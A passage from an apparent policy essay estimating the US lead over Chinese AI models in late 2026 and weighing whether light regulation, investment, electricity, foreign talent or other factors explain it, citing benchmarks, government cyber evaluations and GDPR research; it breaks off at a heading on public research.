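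Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Its main evidence was a ranking from Arena, a company that asks people to compare models' answers. The ranking placed Kimi above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Moonshot's own results were more mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

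CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Kimi could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it. There are 41 flaws, and the model gets credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average.

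The other exercise was a simulated break-in to a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven out of ten. No defenders tried to stop the attack, so the exercise was easier than a real break-in.

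Kimi was well behind on these tests, but the testers called their results preliminary. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so its estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. That is the right comparison for a security agency, but it overstates what an ordinary American customer can get from those models.

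Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports earlier UK AISI work which found that open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack through many steps. Chinese developers may be catching up faster on separate skills than on long tasks that combine them.

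### Why the measures disagree

Some of the smallest estimates of the American lead come from preference votes. Arena shows users two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. Stanford's 2026 AI Index used these ratings to put the American lead at 2.7 percent. A percentage is a poor measure here because the rating scale's zero is arbitrary. If the top ratings are near 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the leading model would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons, a difference users would barely notice. But both models can answer many everyday requests well, so the votes are a poor measure of ability in difficult scientific or engineering work. Users also vote for style, which matters to a company selling a chatbot.

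Bloomberg Intelligence reached a similar figure from LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. The 3 percent gap at least compares test scores, but it doesn't show how many months behind China is, because American models might have been scoring 81 a month earlier or a year earlier. Chinese developers also had only three of the top 15 models, so one strong release accounted for much of the apparent progress.

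Private benchmarks tend to show larger gaps than public ones. A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for that kind of task. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 34 points behind on the private one. The two benchmarks involve different work, so the difference may not be entirely due to one being private. Epoch has found evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers optimise harder for public ones. Epoch's index relies on public benchmarks, so it may understate the gap.

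Self-reported scores also tend to flatter a model, because the company chooses which tests to publish. DeepSeek's figures showed V4 Pro roughly matching models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. American companies choose their benchmarks too, so independent tests are a better basis for comparison.

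Unreleased American models could make the true lead larger than these measures suggest. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 percent for the generally available Opus 4.8 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether Mythos is included. Chinese developers also hold models back. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. A lag based on release dates covers only the models companies have chosen to release, and nobody outside those companies knows exactly how much further ahead their internal models are.

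### How far to trust CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably had a political agenda. There are grounds for suspicion, since Trump's action plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and NIST describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, but The Decoder pointed out that an independent index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

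A political motive could push CAISI's estimate in either direction, since a large lead makes American companies look good and a small one helps officials argue for urgency or stricter export controls. A more practical problem is that outsiders cannot rerun private tests such as PortBench, one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst. CAISI also weighted all five subjects equally, and giving mathematics more weight would have made DeepSeek look closer to the frontier. For tasks that involve using software tools, CAISI ran models through one standard program, which may disadvantage a model trained to work with a different one.

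CAISI took precautions against bias. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check the set-up. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also published findings that favoured the Chinese models, including that DeepSeek was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The eight-month estimate is credible for the mix of tasks CAISI chose, but CAISI's private results would be more convincing if another laboratory could repeat them.

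### The figures at the end of 2026

Several estimates from late 2026 put the lag at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores closed models had on Epoch's hacking index six to seven months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, gives the same range for Chinese AI in general, and 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. These estimates may share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

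Artificial Analysis changed its index's method between August and late November, so the American leads on those two dates are on different scales. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The lower Chinese scores do not mean that Chinese models had got worse. Ahmed thought that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

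Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on an Artificial Analysis index. He measures how long open-weight models take to reach closed models' earlier scores. If American developers have improved quickly in those three months, Kimi can be far behind their newest models in points and still match a model that is only three months old. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

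This evidence supports Premise 1. The United States had the best models throughout, and a reasonable estimate of its lead in released models is six to seven months, though it could be as low as three months or as high as eight or nine depending on the test. That range is *L* in the calculation of the effect of a delay.

The evidence that the lead is shrinking is weaker. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence found a narrower gap on LiveBench. But Epoch put the average lag for open-weight models at three months for January 2023 through October 2025 and at four months in early 2026, and CAISI's chart in May showed the American lead growing. Chinese models have improved very quickly since 2023, but so have American ones. A Chinese model that matches last spring's American frontier shows that China is catching up only if the lag used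 to be longer.

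## Whether light regulation made American technology firms dominant

Premise 2 is that light regulation produced the American lead. Today's frontier AI companies are too young to provide much evidence, so supporters usually point to the internet. American lawmakers regulated online business lightly from the 1990s, European lawmakers later regulated it heavily, and the internet giants are American or Chinese. Few people dispute this pattern, but there is disagreement about how much of it the rules caused.

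### The internet precedent

The best-known American rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. The year before, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it removed some of them, which gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Under Section 230, a website is not liable for most of what its users post, and it can take posts down without losing that protection. A start-up could therefore host millions of posts without checking each one for libel.

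The Clinton administration made restraint a general policy in July 1997 with *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The administration wanted private companies to lead and the government to keep any necessary laws simple, predictable and minimal. It preferred to let industry regulate itself on privacy. Congress later protected particular kinds of data, such as children's, but never passed a general privacy law. This suited companies that offered free services and earned money from advertising aimed at individual users.

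The gap between American and European technology companies is very large. In the talk published by the R Street Institute, Thierer says that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American. He also says that American companies account for 75 percent of the total value of the world's unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion), and European companies for 3 percent. According to him, the United States and Europe were roughly level in talent and leading innovators thirty years ago. If so, policy would be the obvious explanation for the gap.

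*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) summarises and then disputes more detailed versions of this argument by two legal scholars. Anupam Chander credited Silicon Valley's success to low liability for online platforms and weak privacy law, and thought European privacy rules had held start-ups back. Tal Zarsky saw an "inescapable linkage" between the strength of a region's privacy laws and its level of innovation in information technology.

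Section 230 is an awkward precedent for AI, however. It protects a company from liability for content that other people supply, so it probably doesn't cover text that the company's own model generates. It also went further than permissive policy or Thierer's own doctrine. Both let the courts deal with harm afterwards, whereas Congress largely kept courts out of disputes over what users post. If immunity made American platforms grow, sparing AI developers new rules would not give them the same advantage.

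The internet also benefited from some strict regulation of the telephone lines it ran on. American regulators made the telephone monopoly AT&T let customers attach other companies' equipment to its network, and the government broke the company up in 1984. Bradford notes that many people credit the break-up with encouraging innovation on the internet. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a review for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), make a similar point about telecoms rules generally. Established operators often controlled which devices, such as modems, people could connect, and might have blocked later inventions if regulators had let them.

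### Bradford's alternative explanation

Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, bases one of her main arguments on timing. Europe did not regulate the digital economy heavily before 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected platforms much as Section 230 did, and its 1995 Data Protection Directive was weaker than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that replaced it. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe's rules were still fairly light, yet nobody built a comparable company there. CEPA's *Europe Didn't Always Preach Regulation* gives a similar history, in which Europe embraced digital technology and focused on economic growth from 1995 to 2010.

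Bradford's timing argument is a strong reply to anyone who blames the GDPR for the lack of a European Google, since the law took effect twenty years after Google started, but it is weaker against Chander. Europe's early rules were light by today's standards but still stricter than America's. Under the 2000 directive, a company that learned it was hosting illegal content had to remove it promptly or lose its protection, a condition Section 230 does not impose. Zarsky, reviewing Bradford's article for the legal site Jotwell in 2025, called the timing argument insightful but thought it was open to counterargument.

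Bradford attributes the gap to four other differences between Europe and the United States, beginning with Europe's divided market. The EU has 24 official languages and 27 member states, and in 2015 cross-border sales made up only 4 percent of the digital services consumed there. A founder of the Danish ticketing company Billetto complained that his home market was half the size of London. The division comes partly from language and partly from national rules on value-added tax, copyright and software warranties. Bradford therefore thinks a law like the GDPR is more likely to help innovation than to hurt it, because the alternative was 27 different privacy laws. American companies make the same argument for federal preemption of state laws. It is a good argument for one rule over many, but it doesn't show that one strict rule is cheaper than one light rule.

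Her next cause is finance. European start-ups have traditionally depended on banks, which dislike risky loans. American start-ups could turn to venture capital funds, which buy shares in many young companies in the hope that a few will make up for the losses on the rest. From 1991 to 2000, institutions such as pension funds and universities supplied between 56 and 76 percent of American venture capital each year, compared with 13 to 34 percent in Europe. American pension funds could invest this way because the government had relaxed its rules for them in the late 1970s. By some estimates, the money entrusted to venture funds then grew tenfold in the early 1980s. This deregulation helped build Silicon Valley, but it applied to pension funds rather than technology firms.

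She also blames harsh bankruptcy law. Founders often start with savings and personal loans, so a law that leaves them in debt for years after a failure discourages them from trying. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found that the personal costs of failure were lowest in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and among the highest in Sweden, Portugal and the Czech Republic. But Sweden still produced Spotify, while Turkey has produced no company comparable to Google. Research on reforms within single countries is also mixed, and one study of a Finnish reform found no effect on entrepreneurship. Lenient bankruptcy law probably helps, but it can't explain much by itself.

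Finally, Bradford argues that Europe recruits too few talented foreigners. She cites a 2018 study that found 55 percent of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder.

She admits that the relative importance of these causes is hard to measure, and she doesn't estimate how much of the gap would remain after accounting for them. Her article makes it plausible that regulation was not the main cause, but it cannot show that regulation contributed nothing. She also accepts that digital rules sometimes impede innovation, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* points out. She advises American lawmakers that they could protect privacy and other rights more strictly without losing the country's real advantages, because such laws would not dismantle its capital markets or keep foreign talent away.

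Bradford observes that most of the EU's digital regulation has fallen on American giants, including Google and Intel, which received large antitrust fines. Few critics, she notes, say these companies stopped innovating as a result, though she concedes that they might have innovated even more without the rules. But most frontier AI developers are giants or have giant backers, so they are better placed to absorb the costs than the small European firms usually cited in arguments about regulation.

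### Replies to Bradford

Thierer and Bradford contradict each other about where Europe and the United States started. If Americans already had a single large market and far more venture capital by the early 1990s, Europe and the United States were not on an equal footing when the web arrived. Bradford's history is more convincing here because the pension reforms came well before either side had an internet policy. Thierer could reply that investors favoured American companies partly because American law let them grow, and research on the GDPR gives this some support.

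Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, combined the two explanations in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, his September 2024 report for the European Commission. Like Bradford, he blamed a divided market and scarce finance. He also blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. More than 60 percent of European companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment. Close to 30 percent of the unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

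Draghi's figures show that Europe has many rules and that companies dislike them, but not how much innovation the rules prevented. Companies in most countries complain about regulation, and a unicorn that moves to California may be following investors or customers. Still, his report makes it hard to treat regulation as irrelevant, because Draghi wanted to help European technology companies and, having studied all of Bradford's main themes, thought the burden needed cutting.

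The comparison with Europe has a bigger weakness as support for premise 2, because that premise concerns a lead over China. Bradford notes that until recently Chinese officials also left their technology companies largely free to grow. Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, credited the early lack of internet regulation with helping his company thrive. This supports the view that light rules help internet companies grow, but if the United States and China both regulated lightly, light regulation cannot explain why one was ahead of the other.

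### Investment and apps after the GDPR

Economists get better evidence of regulation's effects by studying what happened when a particular rule came into force than by comparing continents, which differ in too many other ways. The GDPR has been their favourite case because it imposed new duties on a known date and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared financing deals for European ventures with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. They used a difference-in-differences design, in which they took the change in the other countries as an estimate of what would have happened in Europe without the law and attributed the rest of the European change to the law. The data came from two commercial databases, Crunchbase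 and VentureXpert. According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, the data covered a period from more than two years before the EU enacted the GDPR in April 2016 to almost a year after it took effect in May 2018.

The estimated effect grew as the research went through successive versions:

- An early version of November 2018 put the fall in European technology deals at 18 percent, as ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reported.
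- A later analysis found 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, according to PR Newswire's *Analysis GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*.
- AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* gave 36 percent for the published article.

These falls are relative to other countries. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reported that European investment was flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere rose by 50 percent. That would put European investment a third below where it would have been had it kept pace (100 instead of 150). Most of the measured effect is therefore growth that Europe missed.

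The GDPR caused Europe to miss the investment boom only if European investment would otherwise have boomed too. Two details suggest that the law had at least some effect. Jia and colleagues found much smaller effects between 2016 and 2018, when the law had been passed but was not yet in force, and they found the largest effects among new companies, consumer businesses and businesses that relied on data. A general European slump would be less likely to produce that pattern. But investors who avoided Europe may have put their money into American companies instead, which would make the gap between the two larger than Europe's own loss. Data Catalyst, an organisation that helped fund the research, promoted it as a warning about American privacy legislation, which is a reason to check the work carefully but not to dismiss it.

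*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that established American investors became less likely to lead European deals or finance them alone after the GDPR. A lead investor assesses the company and organises the other investors, so its absence can matter more than the loss of its money. This result links Bradford's explanation to Thierer's, because Europe's shallow capital markets make its start-ups depend on foreign investors, and regulation seems to have made some of those investors more reluctant.

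These results are more relevant to who enters the frontier AI industry than to who leads it this year. Companies at the frontier raise billions from investors who can afford lawyers, and fewer small deals would barely affect them. However, as Meyers and de Streel point out, few people considered OpenAI a global technology leader before it released ChatGPT. A rule that discouraged new companies could deprive the country of a future leader, but that loss would take years to appear and would not show up in a lag of six or seven months.

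*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), the best-known research on how the GDPR affected products, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

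Bradford objects that more apps do not always mean more innovation, since some are copies. This weakens the figure for exits, because losing a neglected torch app harms almost nobody, but it is a weaker objection to the fall in new apps. Developers can't tell in advance which app will succeed, so if half as many people try, some of the missing apps would probably have been very good. The study is also limited because the law covered almost every app on sale in Europe, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison.

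A lead in frontier AI depends on the quality of the best model, and a country could lose half its AI start-ups without its best model getting any worse. The GDPR limits the collection and use of personal data, which many apps need to earn money, while a safety law like California's SB 53 does not restrict a developer's training data or advertising. The app research is therefore better evidence about strict privacy rules for AI, which could limit what developers train on, than about safety rules.

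### French firms with nearly 50 employees

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) studied the many extra labour regulations that French companies must meet once they have 50 or more employees. These regulations give a company with 49 employees a reason to stop growing. Using company and patent records, the economists found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms did. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that the regulations reduced total innovation in France by about 5 percent.

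This is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation without targeting technology at all. The effect is much smaller than those found for the GDPR, but it covers a whole economy rather than the companies a law hits hardest. The harm was also confined to incremental innovation. Companies still pursued their most original ideas, presumably because a big success was worth the extra regulation. Meyers and de Streel, however, cite research suggesting that the GDPR discouraged radical innovation and moved resources towards small improvements. Regulation therefore doesn't seem to harm one kind of innovation consistently more than the other.

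The French research suggests that a developer just below a threshold in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act might delay a large training run or a sale to stay there. The leading companies are so far above the thresholds that they gain nothing by shrinking slightly, so this effect should fall on firms trying to catch up. Even for those firms, writing a safety plan costs little compared with the income from growing. A threshold that triggered a licence requirement would be more worrying.

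### When regulation raises innovation

The opposite case goes back to Michael Porter, a Harvard economist who argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could lead companies to innovate. Economists now distinguish three versions of his hypothesis, which Meyers and de Streel set out:

- In the narrow version, regulation redirects innovation without necessarily producing more of it.
- In the weak version, it leads to some innovation that would not otherwise have happened.
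- In the strong version, it makes firms more productive overall, even after they have paid to comply.

Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions. The strong one is more controversial.

*Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) provides some of the best evidence on how regulation affects innovation. It examines the EU's carbon market, which requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that their larger plants emit. Because the rules depend on the size of each plant, one company can be regulated while a similar company is not, and the study compares the patents of such companies. The carbon market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among regulated companies, without reducing their patenting in other fields. Those companies hold only a small share of Europe's low-carbon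 patents, so the total rose by just under 1 percent.

By analogy, an AI safety law might lead developers to do more research on security or on detecting dangerous behaviour, but this would not necessarily make their models more capable. Some safety research improves the product, for instance by helping a model follow instructions reliably, but the carbon results can't show how often this happens. They are, however, evidence against the assumption that every hour a company spends on meeting a rule is taken from its other research.

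Meyers and de Streel are cautious about extending Porter's idea to digital technology, where they found very little research. They think regulation can help when it corrects a real market failure and companies have a workable alternative to what they do now. They count Europe's mandatory GSM standard for mobile phones among the successes, because it gave Nokia and Ericsson a large market in the 1990s while American companies were still competing over several standards. The GDPR is among the disappointments, since the EU hoped it would create a European privacy technology industry and the United States now leads in that too. Their review for CERRE recommends neither general deregulation nor more rules for their own sake. CERRE's members include several regulators as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which both supported the project.

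Frontier AI clearly meets the first of their conditions. A developer would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe that its model caused, so it has too little reason to prevent one. The second condition is more doubtful. A power company facing a carbon price could burn gas instead of coal or build wind farms, but a developer told to prove that its model can never help an attacker may have no known way to do so. Meyers and de Streel report that research often finds an inverted U, in which stricter rules encourage innovation up to a point and then start to drive companies away. Nobody has measured where that point is for AI.

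None of these rules required approval before release, which is what supporters of permissive policy fear most. Drug regulation is a closer comparison to that kind of rule. After 1962, American law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before they could sell it. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that this reduced the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists attribute part of the fall to a wider slowdown in drug discovery, which also affected Britain. Even a much smaller effect would be serious for an industry with a lead of six or seven months. The drug evidence therefore supports Thierer's warning about prior approval, but it is a poor guide to the effects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which do not require it.

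## Money, electricity, foreign talent and public research

If regulation explains only part of the American lead over China, the main candidates for explaining the rest are money, electricity, foreign researchers and publicly funded science. An input can help explain the lead only if it makes models better and the United States has more of it than China.

### Money

Developers pay for compute and salaries long before they have anything to sell. A richer company can train a larger model, run more small experiments first and afford more failures.

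In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to *Economy* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. That ratio of 23 to 1 was up from about 12 to 1 in 2024, because American investment grew by 160 percent over the year and Chinese investment by 32 percent. China's lag in models did not double with the ratio. Some of the effect may come later, since data centres take time to build, but extra money may also buy less and less progress.

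The Chinese total is too low. Stanford's database leaves out government guidance funds, which invest state money both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Adding three times that average for 2025 would bring the Chinese total to about $35 billion, an eighth of the American one. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News) also lists company profits, the state budget and loans from state-owned banks as sources of funding, and a count of private deals misses most of these. DeepSeek, for instance, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

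Capital spending is a better comparison because it includes data centres that companies build with their own money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four American companies' October plans for 2026 and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Rhodium estimates China's whole build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

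Estimates for China vary widely. According to *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 陸企主要投向硬體*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, Bloomberg's figure for the leading internet companies is nearly $66 billion, less than half of Rhodium's. The two firms count different companies, and Rhodium's list covers listed companies, so it leaves out ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok. The American totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. On any of these figures, the United States spends several times as much as China.

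Chinese developers also earn less from their models. Rhodium found that their combined annual recurring revenue was about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. In a leaked call with investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company could not afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's analysis, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run. Finance and chips are hard to separate, since sellers on a Chinese second-hand site have asked about eight times the American price for an Nvidia server, enough to leave even a well-funded company short of money.

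American spending could fall as well. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52 percent of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one of the biggest spenders to announce a cut within six months. Chinese companies are under the same strain. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, and had negative free cash flow of 69 billion yuan (City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*). A loss of confidence in AI would hurt both countries, though the United States has more spending to lose.

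The federal government influences private investment in AI mainly through tax and financial rules. In July 2025 Congress let companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment and domestic research, which makes data centres cheaper to build. Direct federal spending on AI is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, a fourteenth of what private investors spent in 2025 alone.

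### Whether light rules attract the money

Supporters of light regulation can reply that investors choose the United States for its light rules, so regulation still produces the lead by attracting capital. The fall in European venture deals after the GDPR and the recent history of Chinese venture capital give this reply some support.

Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. In 2021 Beijing began a crackdown on technology companies, fining Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan and forcing the ride-hailing company Didi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new money.

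The crackdown was only one of several shocks. Chinese rules on asset management had already restricted a main source of private funding in 2018. American officials threatened to delist Chinese companies over their audits, and President Biden restricted American investment in Chinese AI, so American restrictions caused part of China's shortage of private capital. Investors were also reacting to sudden fines and to losing a way to sell their shares, which are very different from a duty to publish a safety plan.

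State money has replaced some of the money that left. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from Stanford's centre on China's economy, finds that companies backed by government funds start with less software of their own than privately backed ones but grow faster afterwards. Yet state money passes through local officials and private fund managers who want quick results. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that lets investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, and about two-thirds of those clauses make the founder personally liable. Few founders would try an expensive and uncertain training method on those terms.

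Light rules alone do not attract this much capital. The United Kingdom does not license AI models either, and it received $5.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025. Its economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, but it received only a forty-eighth as much investment. California's disclosure law, which took effect in January 2026, did not cause an obvious drop in investment. Between then and October, the four American companies raised their spending plans for the year from about $640 billion to more than $720 billion. They might have raised them further without the law, and a licensing requirement could worry investors far more. Light rules are probably one attraction among several, along with deep capital markets, rich customers and the companies already there.

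### Electricity

A shortage of electricity limits how many chips a developer can run. China is far ahead in supply. It added more than 540 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, against 54 GW in the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. The Next Web (2026), summarising the AI Index, reports that China's reserve margin, its spare capacity above peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent.

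Electricity therefore cannot explain the American lead, though a shortage could erode it. China has surplus power but is still behind. Wang describes Chinese data centres that stand idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 abandoned projects. A country needs advanced chips and customers to make much use of spare power.

The American problem is getting power to particular sites, more than a national shortage. American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use 426 in 2030, about 9 percent of the country's electricity. The increase equals a constant supply of 28 GW. New solar and wind farms produce their full output only part of the time, but if the 54 GW added in 2025 averaged 30 percent of capacity, it would supply 16 GW. Two years of building at that pace would cover the growth, provided that no old plants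 closed and nobody else used more. Those assumptions are optimistic, and the forecast may prove low, but the country is at least adding generation on roughly the scale needed.

Before a large data centre can open, the local utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and builds whatever is missing. New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that plants completed in 2023 typically took about five years from their first connection request to completion. Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, but they need air-pollution permits and face long waits for the turbines.

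Faster permits would shorten part of this delay. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. But most projects are on private land, where counties and towns control zoning and state commissions regulate utilities, and a president can't overrule a county zoning board by executive order. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use. Even in Texas, where developers had found land and grid connections easier to get than in most states, resistance led to a pause in August 2026.

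Building the grid also takes more than permits. A high-voltage line may cross several states and hundreds of properties. Only governments and the utilities they regulate have the power to choose the route, compel unwilling landowners to sell access and divide the cost among customers. China's state-owned grid companies build such lines under national plans. To get closer to their speed, American officials would have to plan more, even if they also dropped some reviews.

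### Foreign researchers

Better researchers get more from the same chips. A training method that needs half the compute is as useful as doubling the hardware, at least until rivals copy it. The United States has long recruited many of these researchers from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 38 percent of the top researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States.

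That recruitment has slowed sharply. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The underlying figures measure net flow, or arrivals minus departures, so people leaving the country also contribute to the decline. Net flow peaked at an average of 324.6 people a month in 2022 and averaged 26 a month in 2025.

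Visa policy since 2025 can't explain the whole decline. If net flow fell by 80 percent in the last year, to 26, it was about 130 the year before, already 60 percent below the peak. Better jobs elsewhere and the end of a hiring boom may explain that earlier drop. The data also omit researchers in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two rivals. The United States still has 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors by Stanford HAI's count, over four times as many as India, the next country on its list. A few years of low net inflow will not empty American laboratories, but the loss will grow as older researchers retire and fewer newcomers replace them.

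The Trump administration has made entry harder. In May 2025 it said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, though Trump later said he welcomed them. In September it imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers. OpenAI or Google can easily pay the fee for a top researcher, but a university or start-up often cannot. The administration also changed the H-1B lottery to favour higher-paid applicants, which should help frontier developers, since they pay some of the highest salaries in the country.

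Most of the leading Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. But China now depends less on those who leave. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. A stricter American visa policy would do little to weaken a company like DeepSeek and might send it more recruits.

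### Public research

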